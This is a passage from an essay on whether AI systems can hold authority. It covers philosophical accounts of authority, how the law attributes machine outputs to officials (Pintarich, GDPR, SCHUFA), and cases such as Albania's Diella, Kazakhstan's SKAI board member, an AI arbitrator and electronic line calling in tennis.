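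Placani raises a similar problem for authorities in general. What reason requires may be too vague for anyone to tell whether following the authority is an improvement. People may also be unable to weigh better results against the value of deciding for themselves. She also argues that even when Raz's main condition holds, it may justify people only in acting *as if* the authority were legitimate, not in believing that it is. Staff who go along with a program because it is convenient are in a similar position.

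Programs also change. In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, Christine Susienka (2026) points out that if a model keeps learning from use, any assessment of it can go out of date. She also asks who could understand published details of a model, since most people would depend on someone else to interpret them. An institution can partly address these problems by fixing the version it uses, testing each replacement and paying independent auditors. People already rely on others in this way when they trust a surgeon's qualifications. So a program can meet the knowability condition in some jobs and not in others, and where it fails, human officials may often fail too.

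### Darwall and the standing to make demands

Suppose one member of the yacht club knows so much about sailing that the others would always do better to follow her instructions. A skipper who ignored her would be foolish, but he would not owe her an explanation. As Adams says, it is often rational to defer to a person who has no standing to demand it. If so, someone who gives very good advice but has no authority can meet Raz's main condition.

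The American philosopher Stephen Darwall bases his account of authority on the standing to make demands of other people. As Star and Delmas describe it, authority is a relation in which one person can make a valid demand on another, who then has a reason to comply and is answerable to her if he does not. Authority, valid demands, reasons to comply and answerability each imply the others, and nothing outside these four ideas, such as superior knowledge, can create the relation. Someone whose foot is being stepped on, however powerless or ill-informed, may demand that the other person move. Both people must also regard each other as free and rational agents who can recognise a claim and respond to it.

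On this view, the berthing program would be only an adviser even if its record were perfect. To have its own authority, it would have to be an agent that skippers answer to, and it is hard to see how a skipper could wrong the program by ignoring it. But he could wrong the other members, who rely on everyone keeping to the plan. If the club has the standing to make demands on its members, the program can deliver those demands under the club's authority.

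Star and Delmas consider what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism of Raz and side with Raz. The expert sailor example still makes it hard to believe that superior knowledge is always enough for authority, and Placani notes that Raz does not regard his two conditions as sufficient in every case. Adams builds on Raz but adds conditions that apply to both parties, including trustworthiness. Raz's and Darwall's theories differ less over official posts, because an appointment can supply some of what the expert sailor lacks. A reliable program appointed by the club could satisfy Raz's conditions, and also Darwall's if its demands count as the club's.

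### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka's main argument applies even if an AI system reaches exactly the decisions that human experts would. She thinks someone who is given a life sentence or denied coverage for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision made and communicated by a person who appreciates what it means for their life. She calls this bearing the moral weight. In her view, a program cannot do it because it is not self-conscious and does not share human vulnerability, and a judge who only reports a program's result does not do it either. The defendant is then denied recognition respect, the respect to which people are entitled simply as human moral agents. Judges and doctors also have duties to the particular people in front of them, and Susienka thinks they diminish their own dignity when they hand those duties over.

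Having a human review and sign each result may not be enough. Susienka doubts that reviewers would often overrule the system, given the pressure to conform and save time. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that such people can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for a system they only partly control.

DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, reaches a similar conclusion because he doubts AI's competence. He describes a hospital that receives many casualties from a road accident at once. Doctors have to weigh injuries, ages and scarce resources, and revise their judgments as the situation changes. DeVita contends that this mixture of facts and morality is too complex to compute, though he accepts that AI's false statements and opaque reasoning may be temporary defects. His claim about complexity is a prediction that he doesn't test.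 A good enough triage program would refute it, but would not refute Susienka's argument.

But her argument does not show that a program's decisions lack force. She concludes that people have a moral right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and she sets aside what the law already requires. The wrong she describes is worst when the program's decision takes effect, because the defendant then goes to prison as a result. A human judge who rushed through sentencing forty defendants in a morning would not bear the moral weight either, but the sentences would stand unless a higher court overturned them.

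The argument bears more on moral legitimacy. If a defendant has a right to have a human decide his case, a court may lack the moral standing to decide it by program. This would apply only where the right exists, and it would be strange to claim a similar right over the choice of a salt supplier. Stern (2024), an Australian appeal judge, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm* that most jurisdictions appear to believe that AI "cannot and should not" replace judicial decisions for the present. Susienka gives a good reason why it should not, but the claim that it cannot needs a different argument.

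### Corporations as a test case

Legal systems already have artificial role-holders. A trust company can be the trustee of a family fund or the executor of a will. The company itself holds the post, and keeps it even if all its managers retire. A company has no feelings and cannot go to prison. So a requirement that no company could meet cannot apply to every role with authority, although it might still apply to judges.

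List argues that firms and states are real agents, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without attributing goals and beliefs to them. He suggests that an organisation is a special case of artificial intelligence whose hardware is made of people. A well-organised company is what the philosopher Philip Pettit calls conversable, meaning that outsiders can challenge its conduct with moral reasons and get reasons in reply. List thinks a program could in principle be conversable too, though in 2021 he did not claim that any existing system was.

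The objection that a company has authority only because of the people inside it is true in one sense and false in another. An example of a kind List and Pettit have studied shows this. Suppose a trust company must pay a beneficiary if and only if she is eligible, she needs the money and the fund can afford it. Its three directors vote on each condition separately.

| | Eligible? | In need? | Affordable? | Should the company pay? |
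|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company decides to pay, although every director thinks it should not. The decision's force therefore doesn't come from any director's agreement. But there would have been no decision without the directors. Someone had to read the beneficiary's letter and judge her need, and someone at the company can meet her to explain the result.

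List acknowledges that people make up a company, whereas they usually only design a program and set it running. He replies that if a company responds to moral reasons, it doesn't matter how it does so, and a program might do the same by another mechanism. That seems right, but trust companies are no evidence that the other mechanism works, because their ability to respond to reasons may depend entirely on their staff. A trust company in which a program did everything would be a much better test.

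The corporate case more firmly supports a narrower conclusion, that an agent can hold at least some offices without being morally responsible, provided that it has assets and can be sued. List mentions that the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä deny that either robots or organisations can be morally responsible, but even if they are right, trust companies are still trustees.

### Which requirements a machine could meet

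No machine could meet a requirement to be a fellow human being, with a life that can go wrong in the ways a defendant's can. Susienka's argument relies partly on this requirement. Role-reversibility is close to it, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson allow that a machine might qualify in a legal system that also puts robots on trial. Companies hold roles without being human, so these can only be requirements for particular posts, such as judge or juror.

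Other requirements depend on what a program can do. It must be accurate enough to meet Raz's standard, reach its results because of the reasons it gives, and respond sensibly when someone challenges it. Whether a program could answer for a decision in its own right is disputed. List treats moral agency in machines as a difficult engineering problem, while Tasioulas thinks neither present systems nor the more general ones researchers anticipate could make the necessary commitments.

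Institutions could supply the rest. A council can declare that it intends the program's awards to be binding, fund compensation, arrange for the program's removal, publish test results and name a person to answer for the system. But if the council provides all of this, it becomes natural to say that the council is exercising its own authority through the program, which holds none itself.

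## How the law treats a machine's output as an official decision

A council that exercises its own authority through a program needs a rule that makes the program's output count in law as the act of a person, an office or an organisation. Lawyers call this attribution. For example, the city's purchasing code could make the salt program's notices count as the purchasing officer's awards.

Private law has attributed machines' outputs to their owners for decades without much trouble. In a 1971 English case about an automatic car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by setting it up to take money, and the customer accepts by using it. The contract is with the owner, who fixed the terms in advance. Government decisions are harder to attribute because a statute often gives a power to a particular official, who is expected to consider each case.

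### A tax letter that was not a decision

The difficulty came up in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel all the interest. In early December 2014, Ian Celantano, a tax officer in Hobart, discussed the request with Pintarich by phone. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax itself while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank.

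Celantano entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The computer system generated a letter in the name of a Deputy Commissioner of Taxation, and Celantano did not read it before it went out. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a "payout figure" of $839,115.43, which included estimated interest but was only about $17,000 more than the tax itself. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him money, and he paid on time. The office then demanded the rest of the interest and told him that it had sent the letter in error. In 2016 it cancelled part of the interest. Pintarich argued that the office had already cancelled nearly all of it in 2014 and had no power to decide the matter again.

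Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich about what the letter meant but ruled against him. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires "both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an objective manifestation" of it. The letter was an objective manifestation, but Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest. He wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. He had, however, made up his mind to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay, so on the majority's view the letter recorded a decision about the date but not about the interest.

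The majority took their test from a case about when a refugee tribunal's decision became final. The tribunal member in that case had undoubtedly made up his mind, and the dispute was only about the outward act. Kerr, the dissenting judge, thought a description of how people usually decide was a poor guide when the mental process itself was in doubt. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Kerr argued that if Celantano had dictated a letter, received it back with a typing error and signed it unread, the office could not have disowned it, and that using a template should make no difference.

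Kerr did not think that everything in the form of a decision counts as one. A tax demand from a dog catcher would not be a decision, because a dog catcher does not even appear to have power over taxes. Bergstra's definition requires both a role and intentions. Kerr in effect kept the role but dropped the requirement that an intention match the outcome.

Kerr's test is better for the person who receives the letter. Pintarich and his bank could check who had sent it, but not what Celantano had been thinking. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but said such a mix-up was "unlikely to arise very often". That prediction was risky, because Celantano said the office had "hundreds of template letters around". Contract or estoppel (a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on) might also have bound the office, but Pintarich's lawyers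 raised them only on appeal, and all three judges agreed that this was too late.

*Pintarich* did not rule that machines cannot decide, since nobody had asked the template system to decide anything about interest. The majority also accepted that their test might not suit every issue. But if a decision needs an official's mental process, the output of a fully automated system is not a decision unless a statute makes it one. An agency could then disown an automated letter in someone's favour, and a person with an unfavourable letter might find that there was no "decision" to challenge.

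### Deeming the output to be an official's decision

Australian lawmakers use a clause called a deeming provision to attribute a system's decision to a person. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal legislation, states that a system needs express legislative authority before it can make an administrative decision under an Act, and that the Act must nominate, by title, someone who has ultimate responsibility. The clause usually provides that the system's decision "is taken to be made by the nominated person", who may be a minister or the head of a department. An agency can also be the nominee if it is a legal person in its own right.

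Kerr's example is a 2011 Act on business names, which treats a program's decisions as those of a government agency. If the program registers a name, nobody has to prove that an official thought about it. In Searle's terms, the program's output counts as the agency's decision.

A deeming clause might not have helped Pintarich, because such clauses cover programs that an agency has arranged to make decisions, and his letter came from a program that filled in a template. The Commissioner must also be "satisfied" of certain things before cancelling interest, such as that cancelling it would be fair and reasonable. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel tells agencies to take legal advice before they automate such judgments.

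Deeming a machine's output to be an official decision also does not imply that the machine can decide. The government moved amendments to Australia's disability insurance law in the Senate in August 2026. According to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), if a person asks for a new assessment of their support and the agency has not decided within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, and the person can then seek a review. This refusal involves no reasoning, program or letter. Since the law can count silence as an official's decision, counting a program's output as one is very little evidence of what programs can do.

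Britain's rule is worded differently. The Social Security Act 1998 lets the Secretary of State's decisions be made by an officer or "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". The power still belongs to the Secretary of State, even though the Act, read literally, has the computer make the decision, which sounds closer to giving it a role. The computer can use that power only while an officer is responsible for running it.

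### Where Australian reform stands

Australia has no general law on automated decisions. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission from the University of Technology Sydney, reports that by 2024 federal Acts contained 46 clauses letting computers make decisions, many with no safeguards. Demand for a common framework grew after Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts. A royal commission found the scheme unlawful in 2023 and recommended that the government consider such a framework.

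By contrast, the disability bill as introduced in 2026 would let the head of the disability agency use computer programs to make decisions, even those that involve discretion, an evaluative judgment or the forming of a "state of mind". Brennan and colleagues know of no earlier Australian law that expressly allows this. The clause uses almost the same words as the *Pintarich* majority and attributes to an official the mental process that the majority found missing. The government's summary of its August amendments lists no change to the automation clauses.

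Brennan and colleagues describe a system for assessing older people's care needs in which human assessors took part but had to accept whatever funding outcome the system generated. By March 2026 there had been 834 requests for review. In her statement *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), independent member of parliament Kate Chaney says a Senate revolt forced the government to let staff override the system, though only in cases that are "clearly incorrect".

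In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead work on a framework for federal agencies' use of automated decision-making (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). On 7 September Chaney introduced her own bill, which would require human oversight and the ability to override automated decisions in high-risk cases. OPAX, a site that tracks parliament, lists no progress on the bill after that day (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). According to Mondaq, a legal news site, a narrower duty to mention automated decisions in privacy policies starts on 10 December 2026. So for now, whether a program's output counts as an official's decision depends on the wording of each Act.

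### Germany's line at discretion

Since 2017, a general rule in section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed authorities to issue an administrative act entirely by automatic means. An administrative act is a measure by which a public authority settles an individual case with direct legal effect, so the automated version binds people as the authority's own act. Another legal provision must permit the automation, and the decision must leave the authority neither discretion nor a margin of assessment (room to judge whether a vague legal standard applies). The Australian guidance involves identifying a responsible office-holder, but German law allows an act produced by automatic equipment to carry no official's name or signature.

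Suppose a town charges €120 a year for a dog and €60 for a guide dog. A program can compute the bill because the council made all the choices when it set the rates. If the town may also waive the charge in cases of hardship, section 35a does not allow a program to decide on the waiver. Tax and social security have their own, looser rules. German tax offices can assess income tax automatically unless there is a reason for an official to review the case, and a taxpayer can supply a reason by writing in a special field on the return.

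The restriction on discretion makes attribution easier to defend. When the rules fix the result, it hardly matters that no official thought about the case, since any official would have had to reach the same answer. But when a statute requires someone to weigh hardship and a program produces the answer, attribution means treating an official as having weighed something no official considered. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel mentions a related worry, that a system might apply fixed criteria inflexibly where each case deserves a decision on its merits. This worry applies more to older rule-based software than to language models, which can respond to unusual facts. Even so, a program that exercised discretion well would still not be the person the statute gave it to.

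German law would probably also have treated Pintarich better. Under the same Act, an administrative act takes effect with the content that the authority communicates, and an authority that made a mistake must then correct or withdraw the act. German courts generally interpret official letters as a reasonable recipient would understand them. This is close to Kerr's position, and it shows that courts can attribute machine-made letters to an authority without examining what any official was thinking.

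### A credit score as a decision

The *Pintarich* majority found that a letter that looked like a decision was not one. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union took a broader view of what counts as a decision in a case about a credit score, which it found was a decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. It explained the method only in outline, treating the details as a trade secret, and argued that it merely informed lenders, who made the decisions.

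The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that producing the score is itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when agreeing, carrying out or ending a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as the decision. The lender would have to explain the score without knowing how it was calculated, and the agency that did know would have no duty to explain it.

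This is close to Bergstra's idea that a decision needs "weight for other agents". The Court made the status of SCHUFA's output depend on what its recipients do with it, so the same score could be a decision when one bank receives it and only information when another does. Bergstra's distinction between a consultant and an outside decision taker also depends on the recipient, but he looks at whether management has bound itself to accept the outcome. If a bank always follows the score but is free to ignore it, SCHUFA is still a consultant in Bergstra's terms, whereas the Court would treat the score as a decision.

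The ruling counts against the unstated premise in Bergstra's argument, that a role gives outcomes weight only if it carries authority. SCHUFA holds no office from which it could refuse anyone a loan, yet its scores have enormous weight. A defender of the premise seems right to reply that this is the wrong kind of weight. A bank follows the score because it thinks the score predicts default, not because it recognises a directive, much as a driver brakes for a pedestrian without being ordered to. The score changes nobody's legal position until the bank refuses the loan, and the Court interpreted "decision" broadly to protect people, not to explain how one agent binds another. SCHUFA is also a company, and the Court gave the duties to the company, not its software. The ruling therefore shows that a machine's output can largely settle what happens to someone without any authority, but not that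 a machine can have authority.

### European and British rules on solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR is still the basic EU rule. The Court of Justice reads it as prohibiting an organisation from relying on automation alone unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, people generally keep the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. In February 2025, in an Austrian case about a refused mobile phone contract, the Court added that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed clarifying that the contract exception can apply even if a human could have taken the decision.

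Britain inherited Article 22 and has since loosened it. The relevant provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force in February 2026. They generally allow organisations to take significant decisions by automation alone if they tell people, let them comment on and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so having a clerk click "approve" on every result should not exempt a system from the rules.

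A machine's output has force because the institution using it already has the right to make the decision. A bank can refuse a loan because nobody is obliged to lend, and a tax office can demand payment because tax law allows it to. Data protection law only limits how they may use programs to make these decisions.

### Shared influence and undivided power

Anca-Monica Ardeleanu of the University of Bucharest thinks the traditional picture, in which officials decide and computers assist, is becoming hard to sustain. Legal Theory Blog's *Ardeleanu on Algorithmic Administrative Authority* (2026) reproduces the abstract of Ardeleanu's proposal, which distinguishes human, hybrid and algorithmic models of administrative authority by how far algorithms shape decisions. The proposal analyses authority along four dimensions: legal, epistemic (the knowledge behind a decision), discretionary and accountability.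 Ardeleanu argues that officials keep legal competence while algorithms increasingly shape what officials know and how they use their discretion, so the two share authority in a hybrid form.

The four dimensions help describe the Australian care assessments, where humans had the legal competence and the system had all the influence over the result, but calling this shared authority is misleading. In Bergstra's vocabulary, the system had taken over preparing the decision, and preparing a decision gives nobody the power to bind. Ardeleanu argues that an algorithm cannot hold authority alone because it lacks legal standing. This is true under current law, but legislators could change it, as they did when they let companies hold property and sue.

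The United Arab Emirates has a single general permission for federal bodies to use AI, whereas Australia has dozens of separate clauses. *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities* (Al Amir, 2026) reported on 8 December that a new decree-law lets these bodies use AI to carry out their functions and make decisions, without amending each separate law. An AI system may not replace a federal body, and using one does not count as transferring or delegating the body's powers. Systems may analyse and recommend but, as in Germany, may not exercise discretion. When a decision has legal consequences for people, the body must tell them if AI played a substantive part in preparing it. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) adds that AI-generated decisions need human review.

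### Whether attribution refutes Bergstra

If Bergstra meant openly replacing an official with a program, these laws fit his claim well. A deeming clause leaves the authority with the official, much as the notice on the car dealer's contracts left it with the sales manager. The UAE's ban on delegation even turns his remark into a legal rule. But the laws are weak evidence for his claim, because legislators keep the power with officials so that someone is answerable, and a country has little reason to forbid a transfer of power that nobody can imagine. A better test is whether the governments that have openly given AI systems official titles also gave them any powers of their own.

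If Bergstra meant covert impersonation, attribution counts heavily against his claim. A German taxpayer owes the tax on a fully automated assessment even though nobody has pretended that an official looked at it. Bergstra could answer that he was writing only about agents that everyone perceives as artificial, and many taxpayers may assume that a person was involved. German official letters often state that they were produced by machine and are valid without a signature, but this doesn't tell the reader whether the machine decided the case or only printed the result. Still, the assessment is binding whether or not the taxpayer mistakenly believes that a person was involved.

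Attribution also causes a problem for Bergstra's definition on either reading. He assumes that the agent who issues an outcome also holds the role that gives it weight. This is true of a judge who signs a ruling drafted by AI. But when a program registers a business name overnight, the role belongs to the agency, and none of its officials has done anything about that name. Bergstra partly anticipated this in his footnote about instructions that a machine runs outside the decision taker's control. By his definition, perhaps nobody took a decision about the business name, yet the registration is as binding as any other.

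## Artificial agents openly given official positions

A few governments and organisations have announced that a machine itself holds a post, rather than crediting a program's work to an official or an agency. Because these cases are open about the machine's role, they test Bergstra's claim more directly than attribution does. The important details in each case are who conferred the position and under what rule, what documents the machine may issue, who signs them, who has to act on them, and who is responsible for mistakes.

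### Diella, Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government promised something very like the council's salt program. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced a new cabinet member called Diella, from the Albanian word for sun. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Rama promised that Diella would take all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free". Diella had been the virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, since January. Fortune (2025) reports that the government created it in cooperation with Microsoft.

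The legal basis for Diella's role fell far short of what had been promised. According to Naharnet's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated 'minister' to tackle corruption*, a presidential decree made Rama responsible for the "creation and functioning of the Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'". The Albanian Government's published list of the cabinet that took the oath consists of Rama and sixteen human ministers. Diella appears there only among Rama's responsibilities, as a "virtual Ministry" rather than a minister, though "Ministry" may be a translation error. The quoted clause of the decree gave Diella no power, and nothing in it makes a message from Diella count as the award of a contract.

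Critics objected that the appointment broke the constitution. The German broadcaster DW, in *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), reported that Article 100 requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, able to deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. Sokol Hazizaj, a legal expert, told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens and that no algorithm can be. Gazmend Bardhi of the opposition Democratic Party, quoted by India TV, said the prime minister's "buffoonery" could not become a legal act of the Albanian state. Even President Bajram Begaj, who issued the decree, stopped short of describing Diella's role as a ministerial post when journalists asked him about the constitution (CP24, 2025).

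These objections would probably be decisive if Diella voted in cabinet or signed anything as a minister. Rama's decree avoids them only by making Diella less than a minister, which is close to his critics' view of Diella's legal status.

Parliament didn't supply the missing power either, because a vote for a government's programme does not create an office. On 18 September, Rama paused to play a video in which Diella's avatar, a woman in traditional dress, told members, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their tables, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The opposition then boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which Fortune reports passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber.

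The closest Diella comes to an official act is putting a digital seal on documents. According to the Albanian Government, 36,000 documents from the e-Albania platform carried Diella's seal by September 2025. Such a seal shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not determine what the document states. The civil registry, for example, determines the contents of a birth certificate before it is sealed.

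DW found no evidence in October 2025 that Diella had a real decision-making role in tenders. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, told the broadcaster that it was "just a chatbot". A year after the appointment, Diella still had its title, but the state agency that developed it was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). When Rama presented Diella to the United Nations General Assembly that September, he said its purpose was to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). The government does not seem to have announced any contract awarded by Diella, and it would be strange to keep one quiet after publicizing the appointment so heavily.

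The one real dispute about impersonation in the Diella affair concerns the likeness of an actor who holds no office. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that the actor, Anila Bisha, is suing the government because, she says, she never agreed to let it use her face and voice for the avatar.

Diella takes no binding decisions, so it doesn't refute Bergstra's claim on either reading. It also gives the claim little support, because a government might not let a program decide its tenders for reasons that don't make doing so impossible. The program might not be good enough, or ministers might like controlling tenders.

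### SKAI on the board of Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan went further than Albania, because the body with the power to fill the post appointed the program itself. Samruk-Kazyna, a holding company wholly owned by the Kazakh government, controls much of the country's oil, gas, uranium, railways and electricity. Its revenue in 2021 was equivalent to 14 per cent of the country's economic output (Smolina, *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, 2026). On 26 September 2025 the government, as sole shareholder, elected a program called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board of directors. Samruk-Kazyna presented it as an independent member "with voting rights" (*First in the Region*, 2025).

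The difficulty is that, under Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, "a member of the board of directors may only be a natural person." *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025), a Kazakh law firm's briefing for investors, reports that when an association of minority shareholders raised the matter, the fund pointed to its own special statute, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov replies that this rule establishes who elects the directors, not who is eligible. The special statute also keeps the general company law in force wherever it doesn't provide otherwise. If the fund's reading were right, the government could apparently elect another company as a director too, which ordinary company law does not allow.

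Ospanov seems to have the stronger argument. The right people followed the right procedure, but the candidate was of the wrong kind, so the election may have been void, or what Austin calls a misfire.

The legal validity of SKAI's vote matters to investors only when that vote decides the outcome. In the autumn of 2025 the board had seven members, including SKAI, and it decides by simple majority. If all six humans vote for a bond issue, the decision stands even if a court throws out SKAI's vote. If the humans split three against three and SKAI votes yes, the motion passes by four to three, but throwing out SKAI's vote would leave a tie.

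Such a case might never reach a court. Ospanov explains that the company law lets shareholders challenge a board decision, as well as directors who missed the meeting or voted against it. The fund's only shareholder is the government, which elected SKAI. An outvoted director could sue, but he would be challenging an appointment made by the people who appointed him. Ospanov still advises investors to ask for written assurances that the fund will compensate them if a court invalidates a decision in which SKAI took part.

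Published accounts of SKAI's activity mostly show it attending meetings. At its first meeting, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, to 721 billion tenge. A finance officer could have reported the same figures, and the account does not describe SKAI casting a vote.

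Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, from its annual report, records SKAI as taking part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. It does not list how any director voted. The board met 21 times in 2025, only five of them in person. At the other meetings, directors voted in absentia, which under the company law means returning a ballot. Since SKAI took part in six meetings, at least one must have been held in absentia. Ospanov had asked whether another person would sign SKAI's ballot and whether that would break the rule against directors delegating their functions. Unless the fund counts a program as taking part when it returns no ballot, someone must already have decided how to handle SKAI's ballot.

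The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told the news site Fergana that although SKAI has only one vote, people write its instructions, and outsiders will never learn the wording. Whoever configures SKAI might therefore in effect gain a vote without sitting on the board, the reverse of ordinary delegation, in which a director gives up his vote.

The fund's own documents describe SKAI inconsistently. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* calls it both a "digital Board member" and "a new tool". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its sustainability report, counts eight members, including SKAI. The four members listed as independent are all human, so SKAI is no longer classed as the independent director that the fund announced. The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (May 2026) states that the board "consists of eight people", which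 counts SKAI as a person.

By late 2026 SKAI's prospects were uncertain. The fund still listed it as a member in August, but *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2026), which covers the results up to July, does not mention it. On 11 November the security services detained Nurlan Zhakupov, the chief executive who had presented SKAI to the president, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. Smolina reports that on 1 December the president called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and gave officials a month to propose reforms.

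Other companies that have given artificial agents official positions have mostly not let them vote. Fergana mentions a Hong Kong investment firm that said in 2014 it had given an algorithm called VITAL a vote on investments, and an Abu Dhabi company whose AI system has been a non-voting board observer since 2024. Rules about who can be a director don't apply to observers, because observers aren't directors.

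### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration looks more promising for a machine with authority, since an arbitrator's power comes largely from the agreement of the two sides and no constitution has to change. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, began offering what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties are willing to settle on documents alone. It built the system with the consulting firm McKinsey and drew on more than 1,500 past construction awards.

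Suppose a subcontractor claims $30,000 for plastering, and the main contractor refuses to pay because part of the work cracked. Both must agree to use the system. They then upload the contract, invoices, photographs and their arguments. The system sorts the material into claims and issues and summarises each side's position, and both sides can check the summaries for accuracy. It then assesses the evidence and drafts an award with reasons, which might require the contractor to pay $24,000 after a deduction for the cracks. A human arbitrator reads the draft, changes it if she disagrees, and signs the final version.

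The program's draft, however good, doesn't oblige the contractor to pay until the arbitrator signs it, which turns it into an award. If the contractor still doesn't pay, the subcontractor can ask an American court to confirm the award, which gives it the force of a judgment. The court can refuse only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or an arbitrator who exceeded her powers.

The name "AI arbitrator" is misleading because the program does nearly all the preparation, but the human makes the decision and answers for it. The parties know exactly how the work is divided, so they aren't being deceived, unlike the clients of arbitrators who use AI secretly.

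Unlike the Australian care assessors, the arbitrator keeps the power to disagree, so even constant approval would show only that the program has influence. Her role could still be a formality in practice, for example if she approved every draft after five minutes. Knowing how often reviewing arbitrators change the result would settle this, but a count of completed cases doesn't show it. The public record is thin because arbitration is usually private and outsiders rarely see the awards.

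Nothing obvious stops two companies from going further and agreeing to be bound by a program's answer without human review. Companies already sign contracts that tie a price to a published index or let an independent valuer set it, and a court would probably enforce this kind of contract too. It is less certain that the court would treat the program's answer as an arbitral award, which is subject to special enforcement rules. The American federal statute does not expressly require arbitrators to be human, while French law on domestic arbitration allows only natural persons to serve. The association avoids this uncertainty by keeping a human signature on every award.

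### Line calls in tennis

In professional tennis, machines already make final rulings without human approval. Cameras track the ball, software computes where it landed, and a recorded voice calls "out" if that spot is wholly outside the line. The men's tour adopted this system for all its tournaments in 2025. Wimbledon also adopted it that year, replacing about 300 line judges, while the French Open kept its line judges.

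In tennis matches with electronic line calling, everyone present knows that a machine makes the calls, and everyone acts on them. When it calls a ball out, the players stop and the chair umpire announces the new score. The umpire could overrule a line judge who had made a clear mistake, but she can't overrule the machine, so it has more authority over line calls than the humans it replaced.

A dispute at the Madrid Open in April 2025 shows how far this authority extends. The tournament is played on clay, where a ball leaves a visible mark, and umpires used to climb down from their chairs to inspect it. The electronic line-calling system treated one ball as in, but Alexander Zverev was sure its mark was outside the line. The umpire told him that umpires could no longer check marks. Zverev photographed the mark with his phone and got a warning for it, and the call stood.

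Zverev was bound by the line call even though he did not believe it, so its authority over him did not depend on his thinking it reliable. A bank that follows a credit score, by contrast, trusts the score. The line call was a preemptive reason in Raz's sense, since it replaced the judgment of the players and the umpire.

The calls are final partly because each point determines the score from which the next one starts, and replaying a match to correct an error in the first game would be impractical. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that a scorer's ruling can be final without being infallible. Whether a ball is out still depends on where it lands, so a call can be wrong under the rules and still decide the point.

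These systems do make wrong calls. Their makers have put the average error at a few millimetres, which matters for only a few shots. When players could challenge the calls of human line judges, they were right roughly a quarter to a third of the time, though they challenged only calls they doubted.

The worst failures have been human errors. At Wimbledon in July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal when Kartal hit a ball clearly long. The automated line-calling system made no call because an operator had mistakenly switched off its tracking on part of the court. The umpire stopped play and, relying on a rule for when the system makes no call, ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost the game, and that result stood, though she won the match. The club took responsibility for the error by apologising and changing the system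 so that operators could not switch the tracking off in this way.

### Balls and strikes in baseball

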